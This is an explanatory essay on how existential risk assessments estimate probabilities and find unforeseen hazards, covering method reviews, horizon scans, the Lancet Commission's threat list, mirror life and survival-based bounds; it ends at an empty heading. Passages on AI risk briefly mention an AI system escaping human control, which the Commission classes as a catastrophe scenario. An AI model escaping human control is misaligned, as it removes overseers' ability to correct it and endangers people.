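# Structured existential risk assessment and how it deals with unforeseen hazards

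## What an existential risk assessment estimates

An existential risk assessment estimates how likely some event is to end humanity, or permanently ruin its prospects, within a stated period. Some assessments cover a single hazard, which is a possible source of catastrophe such as an asteroid, a pathogen, a nuclear arsenal or an AI system. Others combine the risks from several hazards into a total. Philosophers and scientists at a few specialised institutes write many of these assessments. Volcanologists, epidemiologists and climate researchers write others, though some of them would never use the phrase "existential risk". People usually want a number to help them decide which dangers to address first, because money and attention are limited.

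No existential catastrophe has ever happened, and if one did, few people could check the forecast's accuracy afterwards. Readers therefore have to judge an assessment by how its author reached it. Structured assessment makes this easier because the author states the outcome being estimated, the parts of the estimate, the evidence, and how those parts are combined, so that someone else can check each one.

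### The outcome, the period and the response

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) defines the relevant kind of extinction as the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. It has to be premature because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only when the universe runs down. The definition excludes our descendants evolving into a different species, and Earth becoming uninhabitable after people have settled comfortably elsewhere, because neither would be a disaster in itself.

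Some catastrophes that humanity would survive worry researchers about as much as extinction. A nuclear war might reduce the survivors to subsistence and prevent technological civilisation from ever returning. A dictatorship with advanced technology might permanently control the whole world. Climate change might permanently cut the number of people Earth can support. The term existential catastrophe therefore covers human extinction and any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's long-term prospects. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe, though writers also use the phrase for the hazard itself. The philosophers Nick Bostrom (2013) and Toby Ord (2020) give roughly this definition, and Greaves treats their versions as equivalent.

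"Permanently" is hard to apply when recovery is unlikely but possible. Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but with about a 1% chance that someone overthrows it. She counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe because it moves nearly all the probability from good futures to bad ones, even though the good futures are all still possible and, on one reading, humanity has lost nothing. An assessor therefore has to estimate the chance of recovery as well as the chance of the takeover, and even people living just after the takeover could not be sure of the chance of recovery.

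A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster below that level, but the threshold for one varies widely. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), would count 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. Other authors require the death of at least 10% of humanity, which today means over 800 million people. The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, which is above the first threshold but far below the second. The upper limit varies too. Seth Baum, the executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), has called existential catastrophe "roughly synonymous" with global catastrophe, whereas under the definition above, a disaster that killed a billion people and after which the survivors recovered would be global but not existential.

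A sentence such as "the risk from pandemics is 1%" tells a reader very little, then, until its author names the threshold. It also needs a period, since 1% a year and 1% a century are very different claims. Converting between the two takes one line of algebra. Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* (2020) is a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. If the annual probability p is the same every year, humanity gets through the century with probability (1 − p)^100, and so

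1 − (1 − p)^100 = 1/6, which gives p = 1 − (5/6)^(1/100) ≈ 0.0018, or about 0.18% a year.

For very small risks, multiplying the annual probability by the number of years gives almost the same result as compounding. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) gives 1 in 10 million as an annual chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact, which is 1 in 100,000 over a century by either method. The difference grows with larger risks. A 2016 paper by Fergus Simpson put the risk at 0.2% a year. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reports this as a 20% chance of not surviving the century, the result of multiplying by 100, whereas compounding gives 18.1%. Both methods also assume that the annual risk is constant, which is a strong assumption. If most of the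 danger comes from technologies that do not exist yet, the risk could be far below 0.18% next year and far above it in some later decade.

The estimate also depends on what the assessor expects people to do about the danger. Beard and colleagues generally read published figures as "business as usual" estimates, which assume that people keep working against a hazard about as hard as they did when the assessor wrote. They suspect that this overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better government, though they add that economic growth can also make global systems more fragile. By contrast, Ord's 1 in 6 already allows for a serious response, and he wrote that without one his figure would have been substantially higher. It is therefore a mistake to compare his number with a business-as-usual number, even for the same outcome and century. An alarming estimate may also prompt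 efforts that make it too high, and no method removes this problem.

### Two readings of probability

On the frequency interpretation, a probability is how often events of a given kind occur over many observations. A geologist can estimate the annual rate of very large eruptions by dating past ones and dividing their number by the years the record covers. This method is objective to a degree, but it still depends on how the geologist interprets the rocks. Beard and colleagues note that many volcanologists consider one widely cited estimate for supervolcanoes pessimistic.

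Frequencies are no help with an event that has no record, and so most existential risk researchers use the other reading, on which a probability is a degree of belief: how strongly a person expects something, given what they know. The person starts with a prior, a probability held before looking at some piece of evidence, and revises it by Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

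The belief is subjective, but its holder has to give reasons, and others can attack the reasons.

Weak evidence leaves people close to their prior estimates. Suppose one assessor gives a catastrophe a prior probability of 1% and another gives it 20%, and both then learn something that is twice as likely to be true if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Their estimates rise to about 2% and 33%. If the evidence were a thousand times as likely, their estimates would rise to 91% and 99.6%, and they would nearly agree. Most sciences can eventually supply evidence that strong. In this field, as Beard and colleagues say, evidence is so sparse that the prior matters far more than usual.

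A degree of belief can also fall without any change in the world. Ord uses climate change to illustrate the difference. People reduced the risk by acting to keep emissions lower than they would have been under business as usual. Scientists also found that the temperature is less sensitive to emissions than they had feared, which means the danger had always been smaller than they thought. Interpreting a lower estimate requires knowing which of the two happened.

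How precise an estimate must be depends on its use. Rowe and Beard note that an insurer, or an official weighing costs against benefits, needs a probability, while someone choosing which hazard to tackle first may only need to know which is more likely. Groups that want to work together sometimes need only an upper or lower bound they all accept. Estimates made for one of these purposes are easily reused for another. For example, the economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate policy includes a probability of human extinction because Stern needed one to decide how heavily to discount future costs, which is a poor reason to quote it as a finding about hazards.

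### Three kinds of ignorance

A known unknown is a hazard that someone has named but whose probability or mechanism nobody understands well. Accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is an example. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate by Anthony Barrett and colleagues that, with 90% confidence, puts its annual probability between 0.001% and 7%. If that probability stayed constant for a century, the chance of at least one such war would be 0.1% at the lower end and 99.9% at the upper end. Rowe and Beard worry that officials will take such a wide range to mean that nothing is known and the risk can be ignored. They argue that the high upper end is a reason to pay attention, and this seems right, at least until someone lowers that estimate.

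An unforeseen hazard, or unknown unknown, is one that the assessors have not thought of. A scholar listing threats to humanity in 1900 could have included plague, volcanoes and comets. However carefully they studied those threats, they could not have listed nuclear weapons, because physicists did not discover fission until 1938.

Model error is the possibility that the theory, model or calculation behind an estimate is wrong. For example, two papers, one by Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby and the other by Ron Fouchier, estimated the chance that experiments to make influenza viruses more transmissible would start a pandemic. Beard and colleagues report that both papers used the same simple model, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. At least one answer must be badly wrong, and neither calculation accounts for that possibility. The usual remedy is to average the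 estimate with what the risk would be if the reasoning behind it failed.

The assessor first defines the outcome, with a severity threshold, a period and an assumption about how people will respond, and then lists the hazards that could cause it. The assessor estimates a probability for each hazard from records, models or expert judgement, and combines these into a total without counting the same catastrophe twice. Finally, the assessor allows for hazards missing from the list and for mistakes in the reasoning. An assessor who skips this step is assuming that the list is complete and the reasoning is correct.

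### How researchers have produced their numbers

Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel reviewed existing estimates of the risk of human extinction and concluded that none rested on a rigorous method suited to the task. In response, they compared seven methods in *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (2013). The methods ranged in effort from asking people for a number to having a computer work through large sets of possible worlds. Tonn and Stiefel judged each method on criteria including effort, transparency, credibility with policymakers and accuracy in other fields, and recommended using several together.

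Beard and colleagues started from the estimates that people had actually published. The summary of their review counts 67 claims and its main text 66 sources, covering 13 kinds of hazard. They rated ten methods from Very Low to High on four criteria:

- rigour, or how well a method uses the little evidence there is
- uncertainty, or whether it helps assessors to measure their own doubt and correct their biases
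- accessibility, or whether a small research group could carry it out
- utility, or whether the results help people to choose policies and explain them

The methods belong to four families. Analytical arguments use no evidence about any particular hazard. The best known, the doomsday argument, bases an estimate of how long humanity will last on where people alive now fall in its history. Modelling methods start from events that researchers can observe, such as small asteroid strikes or laboratory infections. Subjective methods take one person's opinion or average the opinions of many. Structured methods also use opinions, but apply a procedure meant to improve them. In the table, an asterisk marks a rating in which Beard and colleagues had less confidence.

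| Method | Family | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Analytical | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Extrapolation and simple ("toy") models | Modelling | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees (diagrams tracing a failure back to its causes) | Modelling | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks (linked conditional probabilities) | Modelling | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium* |
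| Adapting large scientific models | Modelling | High | High | Very Low | High |
| One person's opinion | Subjective | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Surveys of opinion | Subjective | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Opinions weighted by past accuracy or other measures | Structured | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation (training, or rounds of discussion and revision) | Structured | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
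| Prediction markets | Structured | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

Every method scores Low or worse on at least one criterion. The scores are the reviewers' informal judgements, and nobody can test them against a record of correctly predicted extinctions. The table is most useful as a guide to the resources each method needs and where it tends to go wrong.

In 45% of the 66 sources in the review, the estimate rested at least partly on the opinion of the author or other people, without direct reference to a specific model, data or analytical argument. These included every source on AI, the hazard that many researchers in the field consider the most serious. Some structure was still possible, and one of the AI estimates, by Baum, Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy, used a fault tree to lay out experts' disagreements about superintelligence. Such diagrams help by showing where a judgement enters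 the calculation, but the input is still a judgement rather than a measurement. The review covers literature only up to the late 2010s.

Beard and colleagues accept the use of opinion, since many sciences rely on expert judgement when data are lacking. But they object that researchers often skip easy precautions, such as stating their assumptions or how uncertain they are, and that poor estimates remain in use when better ones exist. They attribute this mainly to concern for reputation, because authors who admit doubt look less credible, and those who explain their reasoning make their mistakes easier to find.

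Their review covers the probability of a threat and leaves its severity aside, even though some of its sources deal with extinction, others with the collapse of civilisation, and others name no level of harm at all. Baum took this up in a reply published the same year. As the summary on GCRI's website explains, the probability of existential catastrophe is the probability that some event exceeds a minimum severity, so an assessor has to study how bad events could get as well as how often they occur. Baum's paper writes this as a product:

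P(existential catastrophe from an event) = P1 × P2,

where P1 is the probability that the event happens and P2 is the probability that, if it happens, the harm reaches the threshold. Some invented numbers show what P2 can do. Give nuclear war a 10% chance this century. If a war would have a 5% chance of bringing down civilisation for good, the existential risk is 0.5%. If the threshold is extinction, and a war would have a 0.1% chance of causing it, the answer drops to 0.01%, fifty times lower, with no change in anyone's view of how likely war is. P2 is also the harder half. It depends on how well survivors would cope, about which there is little evidence, and nobody knows how much destruction would put recovery out of reach.

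Baum also noticed that methods rated as producing good results tend to be hard to use. The methods at both extremes in the table fit this pattern, though weighted opinion is hard to use and its results are not especially good. Since good numbers are hard to produce, he argues, analysts should first ask whether a decision depends on one. An action that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from the final figure.

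Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that rigour trades off against ease, but replied that researchers could easily do better on both. Their original review supports this with evidence that one hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improved people's forecasts. Yet few of the people who had offered a personal estimate of existential risk gave any sign of having trained.

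## How assessors find and select hazards

All ten methods in that review require a named hazard. Assessors can't estimate the probability of a hazard nobody has named, and leaving it off the list has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero.

Most lists of hazards borrow from earlier lists, which are based on history. War and plague appear on nearly all of them because they have killed so many people before. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who observed that a river looks enormous to anyone who has never seen a bigger one. Relying on past experience works tolerably well for earthquakes but fails for anything people have yet to invent. Researchers have developed several ways to search for those hazards more deliberately.

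### Horizon scanning

A horizon scan is an organised search for early signs of new hazards. William Sutherland, a conservation biologist at the University of Cambridge, has run one every year since 2009 to find developments that could affect wildlife. Other groups have adapted his procedure.

To find candidate hazards, around two dozen participants consult their colleagues, and each submits a few issues that are not yet widely known, with a short description of each. The organisers circulate the full list, and every participant privately scores each issue from 1 to 1,000 for how new it is and how much it might matter. The organisers convert each person's scores into ranks, so that people who use the scale differently count equally, and drop the lowest-ranked issues. Participants can ask to restore a dropped issue. Before the group meets, participants look into the evidence for issues they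 did not propose. The group then discusses each issue in turn, everyone scores again in private, and the organisers publish the top 15.

Private scoring makes it harder for a senior or talkative participant to sway the others. But averaging the ranks can hide a hazard that only one participant recognizes. If 24 of 25 participants have never heard of a hazard and rank it 50th out of 60, its median rank is 50, however sure the remaining participant is that it belongs first. Scans are meant to find hazards like this, but only discussion can persuade the others to rank it higher.

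In 2019 Sutherland and his colleagues checked what had happened to the 15 issues from their first scan. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects, six had moderate effects, one had a small effect, and three had not emerged. That is a respectable record for issues that few people were discussing in 2009. However, the review only followed up the issues the group had picked, so it gives little indication of how many important developments the group never considered. Most of the issues were also far milder than a global catastrophe.

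In 2020, Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, led a scan of bioengineering in which 38 participants chose 20 issues. Inviting more people from more fields and countries widens the search, but a scan can still only find ideas that have occurred to the participants or the people they consulted.

### Searching the gaps in a classification

Another approach is to work out what a catastrophe requires and then look for anything that could supply it. Shahar Avin and colleagues, including Sutherland, set out a scheme for this in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018). They sort scenarios in three ways:

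- by the critical system that the scenario damages, from the climate and the planet's chemical cycles, through cells and whole organisms, to ecosystems and human society
- by how the damage spreads around the world, whether through natural systems such as the atmosphere, through networks that people have built, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses
- by how people fail to prevent or limit it, from one person's poor judgement to the lack of any institution with responsibility for the problem

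A nuclear war could send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would spread around the world and cool the climate until harvests failed. A large volcanic eruption could cause harvests to fail in the same way. Avin and colleagues use overlaps like this to find research and policies that would help against several hazards at once.

The gaps are more useful for finding new hazards. An assessor might draw a grid with critical systems as rows and means of spread as columns, then fill in the familiar hazards. Pandemics go in the row for human bodies and the column for things that copy themselves, while carbon emissions go in the row for chemical cycles and the column for spread through the air. The box for a self-copying thing that damages the planet's chemical cycles may well be empty.

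The assessor asks a microbiologist whether a living thing could multiply until it upset the carbon cycle. The microbiologist might point out that photosynthetic bacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen more than two billion years ago. The assessor then asks what would let a new microbe spread unchecked today. One possibility is that predators could not digest it and viruses could not infect it. In *Wired* in 2010, the journalist John Bohannon described such an organism, a photosynthetic bacterium made of mirror-image molecules that could spread through the oceans and draw carbon dioxide out of the air. He did so eight years before the grid existed, but the grid would have given an assessor a reason to ask about such organisms.

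Searching for hazards with a grid is slow. A grid with seven systems, three means of spread and four levels of failure has 84 boxes. Many of these will match no possible hazard, but an assessor has to investigate to find out which. The grid's categories also reflect the hazards its designers already knew about.

### Writing scenarios before estimating them

Carpenter and colleagues think analysts of advanced AI cannot list everything that might go wrong, let alone say how likely each event is. They propose "dark speculation", in which one team writes detailed accounts of catastrophes that have never happened, and insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers combine the results, and the teams repeat the exercise regularly.

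American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a federal programme asked them to suppose that a car bomb containing 15,000 curies of caesium-137 had exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. They had to estimate the property damage, the lost business and the cost of treating injured workers. An insurer can use the location and wind direction to look up which of its customers would be affected, whereas it could not calculate losses from a general warning that terrorists might use radioactive material.

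Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to that time and each Z is the loss from one of them. To estimate the losses, an analyst needs some idea of what could go wrong. The model therefore divides possible events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing a scenario moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one, where underwriters can work on it.

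In an invented example, a familiar kind of accident happens once every ten years and costs $2 billion, so an analyst who relies on history expects losses of $200 million a year. The writers then describe an accident without precedent, and the underwriters estimate that it has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would cost $500 billion. The expected loss rises to $2.7 billion a year, of which $2.5 billion comes from the unprecedented accident.

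The model also supports keeping the two teams independent. There is a psychological reason too, since added detail tends to make a story feel more likely while making it less likely to come true exactly as written. Underwriters who did not write the scenario should find it easier to give it a tiny probability. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to reduce some fears for this reason, as well as to raise new ones.

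Their case rests on the model's mathematics and assumptions, including those about the cost of writing and evaluating scenarios. It does not establish how well real underwriters would assess AI catastrophes. Physicists understand how caesium disperses, and insurers know what buildings in Atlanta are worth, but nobody has comparable knowledge about an AI system that escapes human control. Underwriters also can't tell how many scenarios remain unwritten just by collecting more of them.

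### Selecting from hundreds of candidates

A search can also produce far more candidate hazards than anyone can study, and then the rules for cutting the list matter as much as the search. A recent example is the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which the medical journal *The Lancet* set up in December 2022. It presented its findings in Berlin in October 2026.

The Commission had 35 members according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, and 37 according to Star.gr's *17 Μεγάλες Απειλές Για Την Ανθρωπότητα*. Several outlets say that it examined hundreds of possible threats and selected 17. Star.gr adds that another 314 risks and factors sit below those 17, which would make 331 in total if the pool contained nothing else.

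The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, carried out the analysis. In its summary of the original plan, IHME (2022) named pandemics, climate change, conflict, changing population structure, high body mass index and antimicrobial resistance, and allowed for other threats that might emerge. Malicious use of AI was not among the six named threats, all of which have recognisable successors among the final 17. The founders may have chosen well, but a list often keeps much of its original content, however many candidates the assessors later consider.

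According to HealthStat.gr's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία* (2026), a Greek report on the launch, a threat had to meet three criteria to count as catastrophic. It had to be able to cause the loss of at least a billion years of healthy life by 2100, there had to be enough data to model it, and governments or others had to be able to do something substantial about it.

The unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. The Commission estimates that a billion DALYs is about twice the toll of the Covid-19 pandemic. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains that the Commission measures each threat by the expected difference in DALYs between a plausible best scenario and a plausible worst one from 2025 to 2100. For climate change, Asianet Newsable's *Global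 Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity's Future* puts the difference between 1.8°C and 4.4°C of warming at about 1.89 billion healthy years.

The Commission rated two threats, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, as having "extinction potential". *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) lists the other 15 as air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, climate change, the collapse of international health aid, conventional war, heavy drinking, high blood pressure, income inequality, poor education, natural pandemics, obesity, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing. Obesity has the largest avoidable toll, at 23.1 billion DALYs. CNN reports 10.4 billion for malicious AI and describes the toll of obesity as about the same. The two accounts may use different categories, since the 23.1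 billion figure also covers poor diet and lack of exercise.

Smoking will probably kill more people this century than any asteroid, so a health minister has good reason to rank it near the top. But it will not end humanity, and most of the 17 hazards are listed for reasons that have little to do with existential risk. The measure also counts only harm that people could plausibly avoid, so a hazard that nobody could prevent or soften would score zero, however deadly.

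The size test also tends to exclude rare hazards. If all eight billion people alive today died and each lost about 50 healthy years, the loss would be 400 billion DALYs. If the Commission weights losses by probability, as the word "expected" suggests, an extinction hazard would need a probability of about 1 in 400 by 2100 to reach a billion DALYs. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate of 1 in 100,000 a century for extinction-level asteroids, which gives only about 4 million DALYs. This fits with Dockrill's report that the Commission set aside asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely this century. But the calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and for philosophers such as Bostrom and Ord, that loss is much of what makes extinction worse than other disasters.

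The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, largely took its hazards from a 2022 law that required the US government to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The law named severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technologies. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), written for the Department of Homeland Security, covers the first five and, among emerging technologies, AI. For each hazard, the researchers considered how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it could be and how good the evidence is.

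RAND included hazards with weak evidence and reported that weakness, while the Commission included only hazards with adequate data. RAND's approach seems better for existential risk, where the data will nearly always be poor. RAND also kept asteroids and supervolcanoes in its assessment, so readers can see that they were considered and how their risk compares with the others. However, a fixed list can miss new hazards. Congress could name only the hazards it knew about in 2022, and RAND published its assessment in October 2024, about six weeks before scientists gave a detailed warning about mirror life.

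### Mirror life and the cost of a data test

Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some of the opposite versions. Mirror life, which does not exist yet, would be an organism made entirely of these opposite molecules. Biologists had discussed the idea for decades, mostly as an interesting scientific project. One reassuring argument was that a mirror bacterium would starve outside the laboratory because most of the food there would have the wrong handedness.

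Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell before she joined a group of 38 scientists who examined what a mirror bacterium might do. The group included immunologists, ecologists and people who build synthetic cells. They published their conclusions in *Science* in December 2024, alongside a technical report of about 300 pages.

Immune systems detect bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. Human enzymes also struggle to cut mirror proteins into the fragments that set off much of the immune response. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants with little resistance, while the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It might also find enough food, since some nutrients have no handedness. The authors wrote that they had been sceptical at first but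 had become deeply concerned. They thought that a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody make one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and Adamala stopped her own work towards one.

Very little of this depended on a new discovery. Immunologists knew how immune cells recognise bacteria, microbiologists knew what bacteria can eat, and chemists knew how quickly work on mirror molecules was advancing. Bohannon had described an ecological version of the danger 14 years earlier. But people from all these fields had not made a serious attempt to work through the problem together. Most assessors in 2020 did not foresee mirror life as a hazard, although the facts they needed to foresee it had already been published.

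Two years after that warning, the Commission left mirror life off its list. Dockrill reports that it did so because nobody has created mirror life and it is too early to quantify the danger. That is understandable if the Commission needs data to run a model, but it is harder to reconcile with including malicious AI. As CNN reports, no malicious AI event of global magnitude has happened, and the forecasters the Commission worked with disagreed widely. The Commission could reply that AI systems exist and people already misuse them, so forecasters have some evidence to use. But its assessment covers the period to 2100, and mirror life may be a decade or two away.

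Someone who reads only the final list can't tell a hazard that the Commission found to be small from one it could not measure. The Commission could have avoided this with little extra work by also listing the hazards it could not quantify and what it would need to know about each. It does recommend a permanent monitor to track threats, which would help if it accepted unquantified hazards. Otherwise, requiring data excludes new hazards while people can still decide not to create them, as with mirror life.

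### Cascades and shared vulnerabilities

Some critics think a list of hazards, however complete, is the wrong way to assess existential risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that existential risk researchers focus too much on single hazards that could wipe out humanity. They think this neglects how smaller disasters trigger others, and the weaknesses that make societies fragile whatever the hazard. They prefer the approach of disaster research, which studies people's vulnerability, exposure and responses as well as the hazard itself.

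Two earthquakes in 2010 show why disaster researchers look beyond the hazard itself. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti killed tens of thousands of people even on the lowest estimates, while a magnitude 7.1 earthquake near Christchurch, New Zealand, killed nobody directly. The death tolls differed partly because of distance from the city and the time of day, but also because of the buildings. A list with the entry "earthquake, magnitude 7" would leave out all of these factors.

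Cascades can also make a list's total too low. For example, a war and a crop disease might each have a 10% chance of happening in any decade, with neither able to destroy civilisation alone. An assessor who considers each separately would give both an existential risk of zero. If they are independent, the chance that both happen in the same decade is 1%, and the chance of this at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. If the war raises the chance of the crop disease to 50%, the chance of both in one decade is 5%, and the chance over the century is about 40%. If one in 50 of these double disasters led to permanent collapse, the list's total would omit an existential risk of around 0.8% over the century.

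Ord responds by adding another category, the "risk factor", which is something that makes existential catastrophe more likely without necessarily causing one directly. His main example is war between great powers. He guesses that the prospect of such a war may account for about a tenth of total existential risk this century, which would make it more important than many of the hazards on his list. The estimates can also include vulnerability, since a more fragile world raises P2 in Baum's formula.

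Defenders of lists also point out that governments employ different people to track asteroids, monitor diseases and guard nuclear weapons. Each group needs to know about its own hazard, and knowing that all hazards are connected does not help it decide what to do from day to day.

These answers work only if the assessor uses them. Cremer and Kemp are right that whether a hazard could end humanity by itself is a poor test for excluding it. A list that omits climate change or a crop disease on that basis lacks information the assessor needs. That is a reason to record how the hazards affect one another, which an assessor can do while keeping the list.

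Recording the connections also makes it easier to see where entries overlap. The Commission stresses that its 17 threats are interconnected, and Dockrill notes that their tolls cannot be added together because the Commission calculated each one separately. The Commission's two extinction threats also overlap. According to Common Dreams, it lists autonomous nuclear weapons as one danger of malicious AI, and the use of nuclear weapons by AI as one way a nuclear conflict could start. The Commission also classes an AI system escaping human control as "malicious use", even though this could happen without anyone intending harm.

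## What past survival and past disasters show

Assessors can judge the combined risk from natural hazards without listing every one. Asteroids, volcanoes, exploding stars and natural diseases have threatened humans for as long as humans have existed. If the combined risk were high, our ancestors would almost certainly have died out. This reasoning also covers natural hazards that nobody has identified, because they would have been just as deadly.

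### An upper bound from survival

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) quantified this idea in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assume that natural hazards together carry a constant annual risk of extinction, m. The chance of surviving T years is then (1 − m)^T, which is approximately e^(−mT) when m is small. Fossils of modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so T is roughly 200,000. If m were 1 in 1,000, the chance of surviving that long would be e^(−200), which is a decimal point followed by 86 zeros and a 1.

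To get an upper bound, the assessor decides how lucky our ancestors could plausibly have been and solves for m. If they had a one-in-a-million chance of surviving,

e^(−200,000m) = 0.000001, which gives m = ln(1,000,000)/200,000 ≈ 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000 a year.

If they had a 10% chance, m = ln(10)/200,000 ≈ 0.0000115, or about 1 in 87,000 a year. A longer record gives a lower bound:

| Start of the record | Years survived | Highest annual risk, allowing 1-in-10 luck | Highest annual risk, allowing one-in-a-million luck |
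|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossils, with some older features | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The 10% is the chance of surviving this long if the risk were 1 in 87,000, which doesn't mean the risk is 90% likely to be lower. Someone who began nearly certain that natural risks were high could still think so afterwards, though their prior would have to be extraordinarily strong to outweigh one-in-a-million evidence.

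Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared the bound with other records. The highest fossil estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species a year, or about 1 in 560,000 for any one species. Asteroids at least 5 km wide hit Earth about once every 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. These rates are all well below 1 in 87,000 a year. Eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres are more frequent, happening every 17,000 years by one estimate, but people have evidently survived them. The largest eruption of the past two million years came 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after it.

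The last row of the table is the least reliable. It is based on the survival of the whole genus, although *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals died out, and its figure of 1 in 870,000 is lower than that mammal rate.

An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 0.1% a century. Ord's estimate of total existential risk is 1 in 6, so if both figures are right, natural extinction accounts for less than 1% of the total. However, the bound covers only extinction. Hunter-gatherers had no civilisation, so their survival is weak evidence about whether a volcanic winter could permanently end ours.

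The bound also applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. With T = 81 and a 10% chance of survival, m is ln(10)/81, so our survival excludes only risks above about 2.8% a year, which would come to 94% over a century. For a technology invented next year, T is zero and the formula excludes nothing. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risks are well above the natural bound. They cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were between one in three and even. At those odds, if one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their loosest bound.

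Modern life has made some natural hazards worse. Air travel, for example, could spread a disease that would once have died out in one region. The bound is still useful because it shows how large the change would have to be to justify a given estimate of today's risk. Anyone who thinks natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of ending humanity must think modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous.

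### The anthropic shadow

A record of the past without human extinction may show only that someone is alive to read it, because nobody could look back on an extinction. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) is named after the part of history that observers cannot see because it would have prevented them from existing. The paper argues that past frequencies therefore understate the most destructive hazards. People similarly argue that failed prophecies of doom prove little, because only survivors can count them.

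In their simplest model, a supervolcano erupts during some period with probability P, and humans survive the eruption with probability Q. Take P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. Eruptions strike 500 of them and leave survivors on 50. The other 500 have no eruption. Of the 550 planets where anyone is left to study geology, only 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. In general,

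P(eruption, given survivors) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

In this example, the true probability is 5.5 times the estimate from survivors' records. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no grounds for confidence about events that nobody would survive.

The anthropic shadow should matter most for hazards that people know mainly from Earth's geological record, such as supervolcanoes. Astronomers can count asteroids with telescopes and watch stars explode in other galaxies, and Earth's past luck doesn't affect how many they see.

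Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the shadow undermines their bound. They assumed that a new species must reach some further stage, such as writing or science, before anyone can study its past. If the chance of reaching that stage is the same every year, the correction is small, with the 1 in 87,000 becoming at most about 1 in 53,000 and the 1 in 14,000 at most about 1 in 12,000. Where extinction usually comes quickly, the few species that develop science must have done so quickly too, so their scientists would look back on a shorter past than ours do.

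The correction is severe only if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop. If it always took 195,000 years, only the last 5,000 years would count as evidence, and a risk as high as 1 in 2,200 a year would pass the 10% test. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed time implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe, so science could probably have developed faster.

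### The date of Earth's formation

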